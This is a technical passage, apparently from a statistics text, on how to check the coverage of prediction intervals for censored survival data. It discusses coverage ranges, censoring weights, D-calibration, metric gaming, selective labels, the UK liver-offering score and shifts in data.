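Carvisiglia, Ranciati and Signorelli (2026), in *Dynamic prediction intervals for survival times*, adapted the resampling method described above to patients with repeated measurements. At each update, they summarize a patient's measurements by level and trend, then use a Cox model to predict survival from those summaries. They assume that censoring doesn't depend on the features. Their coverage target also differs slightly, since it applies to patients who are both event-free and still under observation.

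The table shows results for calibrated 90% intervals on simulated survival times that depart mildly from the Cox model, with 1,500 patients at the start and an update at time 4.

| Censoring aimed for | Lower bound alone | Upper bound alone | Two-sided interval | Two-sided, capped at the last observed event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 88% | 89% | 89% |
| 35% | 90% | 80% | 89% | 88% |
| 50% | 90% | 58% | 88% | 79% |

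A two-sided 90% interval can have 88% coverage while a one-sided 90% upper bound has 58%, probably because many of the intervals have no upper end. The two-sided interval ends where the survival curve falls to about 5%, and the one-sided bound is where it falls to about 10%. Under heavy censoring, the estimated curve often stops before reaching 5%. The interval is then unbounded and counts as correct for every patient who outlives its lower end. If the interval is capped at the last observed event, patients who outlive the cap count as misses.

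When the data departed further from the Cox model, the calibrated upper bound covered only 40% to 52% of patients under heavy censoring, compared with 26% to 43% without calibration. Starting with 1,500 patients instead of 300 raised the calibrated coverage by only three or four percentage points, because the additional patients were censored just as early.

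## Checking coverage when the true values are hidden

Carvisiglia and colleagues could report that some upper bounds covered only 58% of patients because they had simulated the survival times and knew every one. Analysts can rarely do this with real test data. Suppose a model gives a patient a 90% lower bound of 12 months, but her record ends at month six, when she moves abroad. The bound was right if she lived past month 12 and wrong if she died in month nine, but her record is the same either way. The analyst can count her as a hit, count her as a miss or drop her, but each choice is a guess.

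### The range that needs no assumptions

Most other patients can be scored. A patient who dies in month four is a miss, and one still under observation at month 12 is a hit, whatever happens later. Candès and colleagues use this to put two limits on the coverage of a lower bound L(X):

P(min(T, C) ≥ L(X)) ≤ P(T ≥ L(X)) ≤ 1 − P(T < L(X) and event seen)

The left side counts every unsettled case as a miss, and the right side counts every one as a hit. Suppose that of 1,000 test cases, 40 had the event before the lower bound, 70 left observation before it, and 890 passed it. Coverage is then between 89% (890/1,000) and 96% (960/1,000). A claim of 90% is inside this range, so the data neither confirm nor refute it. They would refute a claim of 98% and support one of 85%, even allowing for chance in a sample of this size. A larger test set would reduce sampling error, but the seven-point gap would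 remain.

For an upper bound, a case is a hit if its event comes before the bound and a miss if it is still under observation when the bound passes. A case that leaves earlier is unsettled. The lowest possible coverage is therefore the share of cases with an observed event by the bound, and the highest is the share left after removing the cases seen to outlast it. Because upper bounds lie late, many more cases are unsettled. For the machines from earlier sections, half of which have censored records, the ranges are:

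| Bound, stated at 90% | Seen to be hits | Unsettled | Seen to be misses | Possible coverage | Real coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct lower bound, 1.05 years | 81% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 81% to 90.5% | 90% |
| Correct upper bound, 23.0 years | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | 49.5% to 99% | 90% |
| Upper bound from a shortcut, 11.5 years | 45% | 45% | 10% | 45% to 90% | 68% |

The coverage range in the last row includes 90%, so this check can't reject an upper bound that a third of machines outlive.

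In the COVID-19 study by Candès and colleagues, the range of possible coverage was very narrow because no bound exceeded 14 days, and both limits were close to the 99% target. A case could be unsettled only if the person had tested positive in the two weeks before the records ended on January 21, 2021. The researchers also calculated both limits at different levels of predicted risk, and coverage was about right at each. A 60-day cap would have allowed more informative bounds, but then the case of anyone who had tested positive since late November could have been unsettled.

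### Weighting the settled cases

A single estimate of coverage requires an assumption about the unsettled cases. If censoring is conditionally independent, an analyst can apply censoring weights to the observed misses. Suppose that in the 1,000-case example, events and departures occurred independently and at steady rates. The 40 observed misses would then have a weighted count of about 41.5, and the estimated coverage would be 95.9%.

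By this estimate, coverage is below 90% only if more than 60 of the 70 people who left had the event before their bound. Under the independence assumption, we would expect one or two. The 90% claim is safe if most of them changed jobs or moved house, but it may not be if they left a ward to die at home.

Besides conditional independence, the weights require an accurate censoring model. *Targeted tuning of random forests for quantile estimation and prediction intervals* (2025) estimates how often targets fall below a predicted percentile. Its weighted version uses one censoring curve for everyone, which is wrong if some kinds of patient leave sooner. In the simulations of *History-Aware Conformal Prediction Sets for Censored Time-to-Event Outcomes*, methods that corrected for censoring using only enrollment features missed the target coverage even for predictions made at enrollment, because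 later measurements also affected who left.

The common form of weighting uses only cases with an observed event. Mao also keeps cases censored after it was clear whether the prediction covered the true value, and weights each case by the inverse of its probability of staying under observation until that point. Among 1,000 of the machines, this method checks the correct lower bound against 905 such settled cases. The common form uses only the 500 failures, and gives a failure at 30 years a weight of 20.

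A weighted coverage check can also miss errors in the censoring model. If the analyst calibrates and tests with the same wrong model, both steps use the same wrong weights, and the estimated coverage comes out close to the target even if the true coverage is not. Deleting the censored cases is an extreme example, because it gives every failure a weight of 1 in both steps. Fitting a different type of censoring model for the test gives some protection.

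### Distribution calibration

A different approach tests the model's whole predicted distribution. Haider and colleagues, in *Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions* (2018), proposed distribution calibration, or D-calibration. When every event time is known, it works like this:

1. For each test case, read from the predicted survival curve the probability of living past the actual event time.
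2. Sort these probabilities into ten equal bins between 0 and 1. If the curves are right, each bin should hold a tenth of the cases.
3. Compare the bins with a chi-squared test. A p-value below 0.05 counts as evidence of poor calibration.

The bin from 0.9 to 1 contains the people who died before their predicted 10th percentile of survival time, so the model's 90% lower bound was too high for them.

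*An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes* (2024) points out that dropping censored cases would leave the ten shares adding up to less than 1. Haider and colleagues therefore spread each censored case over several bins. If a patient leaves the study when her predicted survival probability is 0.25, that probability must be below 0.25 when the event occurs. The method assigns 20% of her case to the bin from 0.2 to 0.3 and 40% to each of the two bins below it. This assumes that censoring is independent of the event time.

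The test also assumes that the model is right about what happens after a case is censored, so censored cases tend to make any model look calibrated. Suppose a model predicts a mean lifetime of 5 years for machines whose true mean is 10. Its 90% upper bounds cover only 68% of the machines' lifetimes. The table shows the results the test would give for 1,000 machines at different scrapping rates.

| Share censored | Share in the lowest bin (should be 10%) | Typical test statistic (the model fails above 16.9) |
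|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 580 |
| 50% | 22% | 230 |
| 80% | 13% | 64 |
| 95% | 11% | 12 |

With 95% of the records censored, this badly wrong model would usually pass.

Dening, Kavak and colleagues (2026), in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You*, found the same pattern across ten survival methods and 49 data sets. The test rejected DeepHit, a neural network, on 33.8% of data sets with at most 40% censoring, but on only 13.3% of those with at least 80%. For a regularized Cox model and a neural Cox model, the rate fell from about a quarter to zero. Heavily censored data sets also contain fewer events, so some loss of power is unavoidable. Dening and colleagues still consider the bin errors useful for comparing models on the same data. *Good Rankings, Wrong Probabilities* (2026), an audit of cancer survival models, notes that 40% to 85% of records in its cohorts are censored, which is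 enough to make a pass weak evidence.

Later work changes parts of the method:

- *X-CAL* (2021) replaces the pass-or-fail result with a continuous score, the sum of squared errors across the bins, which a model can also minimize during training.
- Simonsen and Waagepetersen (2025), in *A-calibration*, trace the loss of power to the way the older test fills in censored times, and build a replacement on a goodness-of-fit test designed for censored data.
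- *On the calibration of survival models with competing risks* (2026) deals with cases that can end in several ways. If 60% of pumps eventually fail through a worn seal and the rest through the motor, the predicted probability of a seal failure never exceeds 0.6, so its values can't spread evenly between 0 and 1. The paper redefines the expected share in each bin to allow for this.

None of these checks replaces the assumption about censoring. *The C-index illusion* warns that no p-value, large or small, validates the test when censoring is informative. D-calibration also averages over the population, so a model that gives every patient the same correct population curve would pass. *Conformalized Survival Distributions* describes single-time calibration, which tests smaller groups. It sorts patients by predicted risk at one chosen time, divides them into groups, and compares each group's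 expected number of events with an estimate from that group's survival curve.

### Tests in which the truth is known

Researchers can also check coverage on semi-synthetic data, in which no true values are hidden. They keep the features of real cases and replace some of the times with generated ones, as Candès and colleagues did in two ways with the COVID-19 data.

If the event times are known, coverage can be checked by adding artificial censoring. *An Effective Meaningful Way to Evaluate Survival Models* (2023) draws a censoring time for each subject from one of six distributions, hides the event time if it is later, and scores the predictions against the hidden times. Because this censoring is independent of the events, the test can't show the effect of informative censoring.

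If many event times are missing, a model has to generate them. *Efficient Learning of Survival Analysis Models Under Outcome-Dependent Truncation and Censoring* (2026) does this for 59,570 patients, about half of them censored. It fits survival models to the real records, draws a new event time for every patient from a fitted model, and then imposes censoring and truncation on the new times. It excludes the generating model from the comparison, because that model would have an unfair advantage, and scores the methods on a test set with no missing cases.

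*Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models* (2025) creates informative censoring by learning event and censoring patterns from real data, then withholding some of the features that drive the censoring. A team that suspects frail patients drop out could use this design to see how far the coverage of its own bounds falls when frailty is missing from the features.

A semi-synthetic test shows how a method behaves on data similar to the generated data. Beyond the last event observed in the real data, the generated lifetimes follow whatever tail the generating model assumes, so the test is much weaker evidence of coverage for an upper bound than for a lower one.

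### Checks that give too good a score

One common rule counts a censored case as correct whenever the prediction is consistent with the recorded limit. Svensson and colleagues scored censored assay results this way. When used to measure coverage, the rule always gives the highest value the data allow. It would give 96% in the example with 1,000 cases, and 90% for the machines' 11.5-year upper bound, whose true coverage is 68%.

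Testing only uncensored cases can be just as misleading, as the machine example in an earlier section showed. Carvisiglia and colleagues had this problem with data on 1,643 people from a study of Alzheimer's disease, 404 of whom were diagnosed with dementia. Two years into follow-up, their calibrated 90% upper bounds covered 93% of the people who were later diagnosed. But 75% of all the upper bounds were infinite, so no diagnosis time could exceed them, and the people diagnosed during the study developed dementia relatively early, which made them easier to cover. The researchers note that such figures don't estimate coverage in the population.

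Average coverage can hide a failure at one end of the interval, as it did in the same researchers' heavily censored simulations. It can also hide poor coverage in a small group. If 50 of the 1,000 test cases have a rare form of a disease and account for 20 of the 40 observed misses, coverage for those 50 is at most 60%, although the overall range is still 89% to 96%.

### Gaming coverage and length

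Researchers usually compare methods with valid coverage by the length of their intervals. Min, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* that a useless method can produce shorter intervals with the same coverage. In their example, 60% of patients recover within four years and 80% within five. One doctor, Alice, predicts 0 to 4 years for every patient. Another, Bob, predicts 0 to 5 years for a random three-quarters of his patients and immediate recovery for the rest. Both doctors' intervals cover 60% of patients, but Bob's average 3.75 years, compared with 4 for Alice's.

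The same trick works on any conformal method. For 90% coverage, the method can return a single point for a random 4% of cases and a 93.75% interval for the rest. This shortens the average interval when a higher coverage level adds little length, for example when errors fall into two clusters. In one such simulation with an 80% target, the average length fell from 21.9 to 21.3 and coverage stayed at about 80%. Checking coverage separately by group doesn't reveal the trick, because the single points are spread evenly across groups.

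Min and colleagues present the trick as a warning and propose also measuring interval stability, which is how much the interval for the same case changes between runs. In practice, they are concerned about methods that involve randomness, such as a neural network that gives different widths each time it is retrained. Reporting only the most favorable run would shorten the intervals without using any information about the cases. Checking stability wouldn't catch every use of the trick, though, because Bob's intervals would be the same in every run if he chose his unlucky patients by the last digit of their record number.

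Lower bounds are even easier to game. A method that gives nine patients in ten a bound of zero and the tenth a bound of 1,000 years has 90% coverage and an average bound of 100 years. The problem shows in the median bound, which is zero. The method of Candès and colleagues limits how far the average can be inflated because no bound can exceed the chosen threshold.

Censoring also distorts interval length. Carvisiglia and colleagues truncated infinite intervals at the last observed event before measuring them. In one set of simulations, the average length of the uncalibrated intervals fell from 11.9 to 8.1 as censoring went from light to heavy, while coverage of the upper bound fell from 89% to 52%. The intervals looked more precise because the last observed event came earlier.

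### Before release

Starting with the checks that assume least makes it easier to see which conclusions depend on an assumption:

1. Count the hits, misses and unsettled cases on held-out data, separately for each end of the interval, and report the possible range of coverage. Do the same for groups chosen in advance.
2. Estimate coverage with censoring weights, using a different censoring model from the one used in calibration. Work out how many unsettled cases would have to be misses for the claim to fail.
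3. If that number is plausible, trace a random sample of the people who left. If 2 of 20 traced people had the event before their bound, about 7 of the 70 in the example did, and coverage is about 95%.
4. Test the model's calibration. A failure is informative, but a pass means little if most records are censored.
5. Run a semi-synthetic test with the real features and follow-up times, including a version in which a hidden feature affects both dropout and the event.
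6. Look at the spread of the intervals as well as their average length, count the bounds that are zero or infinite, and retrain the model several times to see whether individual intervals change.

If the upper end fails step 1 because nearly half the cases are unsettled, releasing only the lower bound is the safer choice.

### After release

Once the model is in use, early outcomes give a misleading estimate of coverage. Suppose 1,000 patients each receive a 90% lower bound of 24 months on the same day. After six months, 30 have died and nobody has reached the bound, so every settled case is a miss and coverage among settled cases is 0%. With upper bounds, every early outcome is a hit, so a manufacturer using a 23-year upper bound can't see a miss until year 23.

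The observed count is best compared with the number of events the model predicted by the same date. If it predicted 25 deaths in six months, 30 is well within chance and 60 is a strong warning. The bound allows about 100 deaths before month 24, so 120 deaths at any point before then would refute the 90% claim, but confirming it takes the full 24 months. The team can also record predictions that can be checked sooner, such as each patient's chance of dying within six months. Good results on these support the early part of the predicted distribution but leave the later part untested.

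Some problems show up before any outcome is known. If new patients differ from the calibration cases in age or diagnosis, or leave follow-up at a different rate, the censoring weights may no longer be right.

Late reports make the lower bounds look more reliable than they are. If deaths take three months to reach the database, some patients who died recently are still recorded as alive. The simplest fix is to end each patient's follow-up at the last date for which reports are complete. *Learning Survival Models with Right-Censored Reporting Delays* (2025) accounts for these delays within the survival model.

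Frequent checks also make false alarms more likely. A test with a 5% false alarm rate, repeated every month for five years, will probably flag a sound model at some point. Anytime-valid tests limit the overall false alarm rate no matter how often a team checks, and *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) applies them to deployed loan-risk models. A team that uses an ordinary test can choose a few review dates in advance and set a stricter threshold at each one.

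## What goes wrong when an interval drives decisions

A prediction interval can pass every check before release and still mislead the people who act on it. A hospital that uses lower bounds to pick patients for lighter treatment needs those bounds to be right for the patients it picks. The score used to evaluate the intervals may count only the first few years of a patient's survival. A lender sees repayments only from people it lent to, and an airline may fly its engines in conditions absent from the model's training data.

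Most of the evidence on these failures comes from past records or simulated data, where no doctor, lender or airline acted on the intervals. Such tests can show that a rule would have failed, but not that it has hurt anyone. The UK's scheme for offering donor livers is an exception because it affects who gets a transplant, but its score is a single number without an interval.

### Picking cases by their bounds

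Suppose 1,000 patients each receive a 90% lower bound on survival time, and 100 of them die before reaching it, so coverage is exactly 90%. The hospital then chooses the 200 patients with the highest bounds for lighter treatment. All 100 misses could be among those 200 without violating marginal coverage, in which case half of the chosen patients would die before reaching their bounds.

Even in less extreme cases, choosing by the bound tends to select a disproportionate share of misses. A bound can be high because the patient is healthy or because the model is too optimistic about her. The machines from earlier sections have a correct 90% lower bound of 1.05 years. Suppose a useless model gives a random half of them a bound of 0.5 years and the other half 1.6 years. About 5% of the first half and 15% of the second fail before their bound, so overall coverage is 90%. A buyer who accepts only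 machines with a bound above one year gets the half with 85% coverage.

Sesia and Svetnik (2025), in *Conformal Survival Bands for Risk Screening under Right-Censoring*, control the error rate among the chosen patients directly. Suppose a hospital wants to flag patients who will live at least three years, and accepts that up to 20% of those it flags may die sooner. Their method works like this:

1. Fit a survival model and a censoring model on the training set.
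2. For each new patient, read off the predicted probability of surviving three years.
3. Among the calibration patients, find those who died within three years but had looked at least as safe, meaning that the model gave them at least that probability of living past their actual time of death. Add up their censoring weights, and divide by the total weight of all observed deaths, after adding 1 to both totals. The result is the new patient's p-value.
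4. Sort the p-values of all m new patients. Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most 0.2 × k/m, and flag those k patients.

A small p-value means that few of the patients who died early had looked as safe as this one. Step 4 is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for testing many hypotheses at once. Suppose five new patients have p-values of 0.01, 0.05, 0.11, 0.30 and 0.60, and the limits for k = 1 to 5 are 0.04, 0.08, 0.12, 0.16 and 0.20. The third p-value is below its limit and the fourth and fifth are above theirs, so the hospital flags the three patients with the smallest p-values.

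The limit holds because the probability that a patient both dies within three years and gets a p-value of 0.12 or less is at most 0.12. Among five patients, the expected number of such deaths is therefore at most 0.6, which is 20% of the three flagged. The full proof also has to account for the cut-off depending on the data. With censored records, the limit holds only in large samples with an accurate censoring model.

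Sesia and Svetnik repeat the calculation in the other direction, to find high-risk patients, and at many time points. This gives a band around each patient's survival curve, and a patient counts as low-risk if the whole band lies above 80% at three years. The guarantee applies to the flagged group, not to each patient's chance of survival, although the band looks like a confidence interval for that chance. The guarantee requires the hospital to choose the time and the threshold in advance.

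In one of their simulations, the survival model was trained on a different population from the patients it had to screen. Used directly, the model rated every patient as low-risk, but only 54% survived to the chosen time, against a target of 80%. The bands flagged no patients as low-risk. With a model trained on the right population, they flagged 49% of patients, almost exactly the half who really were low-risk. The bands can also fail, as they did in a harder simulation where the censoring model was trained on too few records and the survival rate among flagged patients fell below the target.

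The failures were much rarer in seven public medical data sets with four screening tasks each. The survival rate among selected patients was on the right side of the threshold in 54% to 71% of the 28 combinations for the uncalibrated models and in 86% to 96% for the bands. Censoring left almost all the other combinations undecided, and no model clearly failed on more than one. On average, the bands assigned only 25% to 30% of patients to a risk group, while the uncalibrated models assigned 50%.

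### Choosing low-risk cancer patients

A hospital could also fix a cut-off on the predicted survival probability and measure the event rate among held-out patients above it. This works for one cut-off, but if the hospital tries 200 and keeps the lowest one that looks safe, it will often keep one that looked safe by luck.

*Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* (Sesia and Svetnik, 2025) adapts the Learn-Then-Test procedure to censored data. The procedure starts from a strict cut-off, estimates the event rate among the patients above it, and calculates an upper confidence limit for that rate. It then relaxes the cut-off step by step and stops before the first one whose limit exceeds the target. Because it stops at the first failure, trying many cut-offs doesn't add to the risk of error. It runs from two starting points and splits the allowed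 error between them. In tests on partly simulated data, the careless search exceeded the target event rate at three months in about 19% of trials, when it should have done so in at most 10%. The stepwise search stayed within that 10%.

The researchers compared these rules on the records of 7,000 US patients with advanced lung cancer. They wanted to select a group in which no more than 10% would have the event within a given time, as a trial of gentler treatment might require. They repeated the analysis on 100 random splits, each with 5,000 patients for training, 1,000 for calibration and 1,000 for testing. The table shows results for a gradient-boosting model. It gives the number selected out of 1,000, averaged over all splits, and the event rate among those selected, averaged over only the splits in which the rule selected anyone. The event rates are ranges because some patients left observation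 early.

| Time horizon | Model's own probabilities | Benjamini–Hochberg method | Stepwise search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 833 (9–12%) | 874 (10–12%) | 740 (8–11%) |
| 3 months | 711 (11–15%) | 570 (10–14%) | 346 (8–12%) |
| 6 months | 501 (17–24%) | 140 (10–18%) | 17 (9–17%) |
| 9 months | 392 (23–34%) | 17 (12–26%) | 0 |

At six months, the uncalibrated rule would have put 501 patients in the low-risk group, whose event rate was about twice the acceptable level. The rule failed this way on real records, though no doctor used it to choose a treatment. With two other survival models, a Cox model and a random forest, the uncalibrated rule was too cautious. A hospital can't tell in advance whether the rule will be too lax or too cautious with its own model.

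The Benjamini–Hochberg method was less reliable at nine months, when it selected anyone in only 30% of splits. It controls the average share of errors over all groups of patients, and counts a group with no selections as having no errors. Suppose it selects nobody in 90 of 100 groups and, in the other ten, selects only patients who go on to have the event. The average error rate is 10%, which meets a 10% target even though every selection was a mistake. The researchers therefore resample the new patients many times, and select nobody unless at least 90% of the resamples lead to a selection. They recommend the high-probability methods, such as the stepwise search, when few patients are likely to qualify.

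Two details affect how well this works with censored data. The first is how accurate the censoring model is for selected patients who have the event, because the error from a bad censoring model depends only on them. A model that is accurate on average can still be wrong for these patients. In a simulation where the highest-risk patients left observation soonest, plain weighting let too many events through as the censoring model got worse, while the doubly robust version stayed within the target because its survival model was right. The second detail is the time at which the predicted survival curve is read. Reading it at the horizon, as the bands do, led to no selections when the calibration set was large. Using a later time, tuned on the training data, came close to the best possible result.

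### Benefits beyond the horizon

Many models predict survival only up to a fixed time, because the data end there. In the COVID-19 study by Candès and colleagues, no bound could exceed 14 days, so the half of patients with the lowest predicted risk all had the same bound. This is harmless if doctors use the bounds to find patients in danger within two weeks, but if they used them to rank patients by expected length of life, patients with very different prospects would be tied.

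The UK's liver-offering scheme is an example of a decision that depends on a fixed time horizon. When a liver becomes available, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the scheme, calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for each suitable patient. The score is the patient's estimated five-year survival with that liver minus their estimated five-year survival on the waiting list. The scheme ranks patients by score and offers the liver in that order. It does not use the score for some groups, such as children who are on only one list.

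Most recipients outlive the horizon. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Annual Report on Liver Transplantation 2024/2025*, 83% of adults are alive five years after a first planned transplant from a deceased donor. The table compares two invented patients with constant death rates, and the younger has this 83% chance of surviving five years.

| | Younger patient | Older patient |
|---|---|---|
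| Average survival with a transplant | 26.8 years | 13.4 years |
| Average survival without one | 5.0 years | 2.5 years |
| Gain over a lifetime | 21.8 years | 10.9 years |
| Chance of being alive at five years with a transplant | 83% | 69% |
| Chance of being alive at five years without one | 37% | 14% |
| Gain at five years | 46 points | 55 points |

A score that ignores survival beyond five years ranks the older patient first, although the younger one would gain twice as many years in total. Ranking by average time lived within the five years gives the same order, with gains of 2.0 years for the older patient and 1.4 for the younger. A prediction interval for survival up to five years would not help, because it would also leave out the later years.

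According to Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*, donor livers moved from younger to older patients after the scheme introduced the score. Death rates also evened out across the age range, and deaths on the waiting list fell in the short term. The paper reports these changes in real patients as background to its modelling, not as results of it. It is less certain that the five-year horizon caused the shift towards older patients. The horizon would push in that direction, as the table shows, but the score also depends on how the two survival models adjust for each patient's risk.

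Two months earlier, the scheme's own advisers, Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024), had published an evaluation, *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. They reported that deaths on the waiting list fell in the first two years and that survival after transplant did not worsen. They concluded that the scheme had met its objectives and said monitoring would continue, including for signs that some patients might be at a disadvantage. NHS Blood and Transplant has since published monitoring results for the first 90 months, which cover 6,623 transplants.

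The two accounts are compatible, because the scheme can save lives on the waiting list and still give younger patients fewer livers than a lifetime measure would. A longer horizon would count more of the benefit to younger patients, but it would also rely on survival estimates for later years, when there are fewer deaths to learn from and the upper end of any interval is least reliable.

### Outcomes that depend on an earlier decision

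A bank learns whether someone repays a loan only if it grants the loan, so a refused applicant's target is missing, not censored. Similarly, a hospital learns how a patient does without surgery only if nobody operates. Researchers call such targets selective labels because an earlier decision determined which ones could be observed.

Suppose 500 salaried and 500 self-employed people apply for a loan, and the bank lends to 400 of the salaried applicants and 100 of the self-employed. The bank wants a lower bound on the time until a borrower first misses a payment, and it considers using 12 months for everyone. Within a year, 20 borrowers in each group miss a payment. The bound holds for 92% of borrowers, but most borrowers are salaried, while only half of the applicants were.

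Weighting corrects for this the same way it corrects for censoring. Each salaried borrower stands for 500/400 = 1.25 applicants, and each self-employed borrower for 500/100 = 5. The weighted number of misses is 25 + 100 = 125 out of 1,000, so the estimated coverage for all applicants is 87.5%.

The repair works only if the recorded features explain the bank's decisions. Suppose a loan officer met the self-employed applicants and turned away those who seemed to be struggling, so that the 100 who got loans were the safest of them. If 40% of the other 400 would have missed a payment within a year, the real coverage for all applicants would be 79.5%, and the bank could not detect this from the weights. The loan officer's impression plays the same role as hidden frailty in informative censoring.

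Weighting also needs comparable cases. If the bank had never lent to self-employed applicants, there would be no self-employed borrowers to weight, however large the data set. The 12-month bound could hold for none or all of these applicants, so coverage across all applicants could be anywhere from 47.5% to 97.5%. A model would still produce intervals for self-employed applicants, but they would be based entirely on salaried people. The bank can narrow the range only by assuming that the two groups behave alike or by lending to some self-employed people.

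### Features missing at the time of use

The information behind past decisions is sometimes in the training records but missing when the model is used. For example, a hospital may train a model on complete patient histories, while a clinic that uses it has only a few basic measurements. Barnatchez, Josey and colleagues (2026) build prediction intervals for this situation in *Debiased Machine Learning for Conformal Prediction of Counterfactual Outcomes Under Runtime Confounding*. Their intervals cover the outcome a new patient would have under a particular treatment.

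Write X for all the features in the training records and V for those also available at the clinic. The weight of a past patient who received the treatment has two parts:

(1 / g(X)) × (1 − κ(V)) / κ(V)

Here g(X) is the probability that a patient with features X received the treatment, and κ(V) is the probability that a patient with features V comes from the training data rather than from the clinic. The g(X) part of the weight corrects for how doctors chose the treatment, and the κ(V) part corrects for differences between the two groups of patients. If a patient had a one in five chance of the treatment, and patients like her are twice as common at the clinic as in the training data, her weight is 5 × 2 = 10. The interval's width comes from the weighted errors, as in ordinary weighted conformal prediction, but the interval uses only V.

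Dropping the features that the clinic lacks is simpler, but it loses the information needed for g. In simulations with a 90% target, the resulting intervals had the wrong coverage at every sample size, and the error grew with the number of missing features. Coverage was too high with one of the two error scores that Barnatchez and colleagues tried and too low with the other, so users couldn't assume that the intervals were cautious. Weighting by the formula gave about 90% coverage. A more elaborate version that also models the outcome gave intervals that were at least as narrow. On 1,000 partly simulated data sets based on an education trial, both versions had approximately valid coverage, with a slight bias in the more elaborate one.

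These results depend on conditions that data cannot confirm. The training records must include every feature that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, and every kind of patient must have had some chance of receiving the treatment. Patients with the same V must also fare equally well under the treatment in both groups. Barnatchez and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail if the records omit something that influenced the decision. They left survival outcomes for later work, so their method doesn't yet handle targets that are also censored.

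### When the model creates its own gaps

Selective labels become harder to correct once decisions depend on the model. Suppose a maintenance team replaces every pump when it reaches its lower predictive bound. Later records stop at the bound, so they show which pumps failed before it but not how much longer the others would have lasted. The team can detect a bound that is too high, because too many pumps will break before reaching it, but if the bound is too low, the team will keep replacing good pumps without finding out.

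Lending has the same imbalance. A bank that wrongly approves a group of applicants sees the missed payments and can correct its model, but it gets no such evidence when it wrongly refuses a group. Harm to refused applicants is plausible but hard to document, because the outcomes that would show it are missing.

A simple remedy is to ignore the rule for a few cases chosen at random. If the team leaves one pump in 20 running past its bound, each of those gets a weight of 20, and the next model has some data on long lives. The estimates will be noisy, since a few pumps carry most of the weight. Pumps left running may also fail in use, a risk the team might accept for a garden pump but not for an aircraft engine. Where random exceptions are unacceptable, differences between decision-makers can help. If some loan officers are more lenient than others and applicants reach them by chance, the officers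 can serve as an instrument, like the survey interviewers in the study by Lee and colleagues.

The liver score depends on the same kind of missing outcome. A patient who receives a liver leaves the waiting list, so nobody observes how long she would have lived without the transplant. If the scheme works as intended, the patients with the most to gain receive livers first, so an estimate of survival on the list has to account for why they left the list.

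### When conditions change

Calibration uses past errors to set the width of new intervals, which works only if new errors resemble past ones. Suppose a model's errors for one brand of pump are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 3 months. The 90% interval extends 4.9 months on either side of the prediction. Then the supplier changes a part, and pumps fail on average 3 months earlier than predicted. The same interval now covers 74% of pumps, and almost all the misses are early failures.

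AstraZeneca's laboratory data show how much real records can change. *Temporal distribution shift in real-world pharmaceutical data* (Friesacher, Svensson and colleagues, 2025) used the same 15 assays as Svensson and colleagues, again divided by date into five periods. Its models predicted the probability that a compound would fall on the preferred side of a threshold. The study therefore concerns the calibration of yes-or-no predictions rather than the coverage of intervals, but the calibration methods it tested also rely on held-out data from an earlier period.

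The project assays changed more over time than general ones such as solubility, as Svensson and colleagues had found for the measured values. Chemists on a project work through one family of compounds after another, so both the structures and the share of successful compounds change, while the general assays take compounds from every project. On one project assay, the change was large enough that a Bayesian neural network trained on the first three periods ranked the compounds of the last period much worse than chance, scoring 0.29 where random guessing scores 0.5.

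Friesacher and colleagues also adjusted the predicted probabilities using data from the period just before the test. For an ensemble of neural networks, this improved calibration on four of the seven project assays and four of the eight general ones. The benefit shrank as the compounds used for the adjustment became less similar to the test compounds, and for some assays the adjustment made calibration worse. The best method in one period was often not the best in the next. Friesacher and colleagues conclude that a company has to re-evaluate its models whenever newer data arrive.

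They suggest that regression models may cope better, because a predicted number shows how far a compound is from the threshold and a yes-or-no label does not. Svensson and colleagues trained models on the actual values and censored labels from the same assays, and found that ensembles and Bayesian networks improved the uncertainty estimates for project assays too. The comparison between the two studies is indirect because they used different scores.

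The liver scheme has had problems with ageing data while in use. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021) reports that attempts to update the score's estimates produced some unexpected results, which an investigation traced to the choice of baseline year. The scheme's advisers agreed to change the baseline from the earliest year of registration to the most recent group, from 2013 to 2016. If survival on the waiting list improves over the years, an old baseline overstates the danger of waiting. The document is evidence that the baseline needed attention, but it does not show that the old one harmed any patient.

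### Engines in new conditions

Prediction intervals for engine life lose much more coverage, though the change is in operating conditions and not over time. *Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life Prediction with Reliable Prediction Intervals* (Diao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated NASA data on jet engines run until failure, with one set under a single operating condition and another under several. A neural network used sensor data from recent flights to predict the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the remaining cycles, which gives an 80% interval.

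The table shows the coverage of a plain version of the network after Diao and colleagues moved it from one set to the other. Fine-tuning means training the network further on some engines from the new set, and recalibration means adjusting the interval's width using engines from that set.

| Stage | Single condition to several | Several conditions to single |
|---|---|---|
| Moved without changes | 26% | 26% |
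| After fine-tuning | 81% | 60% |
| After fine-tuning and recalibration | 82% | 91% |

An interval labeled 80% therefore covered about a quarter of the true values until the network had learned from the new conditions. In the second column, recalibration doubled the average width from 25 to 50 cycles and raised coverage above the target. The researchers' full method, which gives more weight to engines near failure and penalizes predictions that are too long, covered about 80% in both directions over three runs. In the second direction, its intervals averaged 41 cycles, narrower than those of the recalibrated plain version.

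Both repairs used engines from the new conditions with known failure times. An airline that has just changed its routes has no such engines yet, and most of its early records would be censored. The drop to 26% is evidence that moving a model to new conditions without adjustment is dangerous, but it comes from simulated engines, so harm to an actual fleet is only plausible.

Diao and colleagues also capped the engine labels, recording every remaining life above 125 cycles as 125, because the long healthy phase makes training harder. An engine with 250 cycles left therefore counts as covered if its interval runs from 100 to 130. The reported coverage is for the capped life, so the upper end of an interval doesn't show how long a healthy engine will last. The cap doesn't make the lower end less safe, and a mechanic needs only that end to decide whether an engine can safely make its next few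 flights. But the upper end would mislead a manager ordering engines for the next several years.

### What official rules ask for

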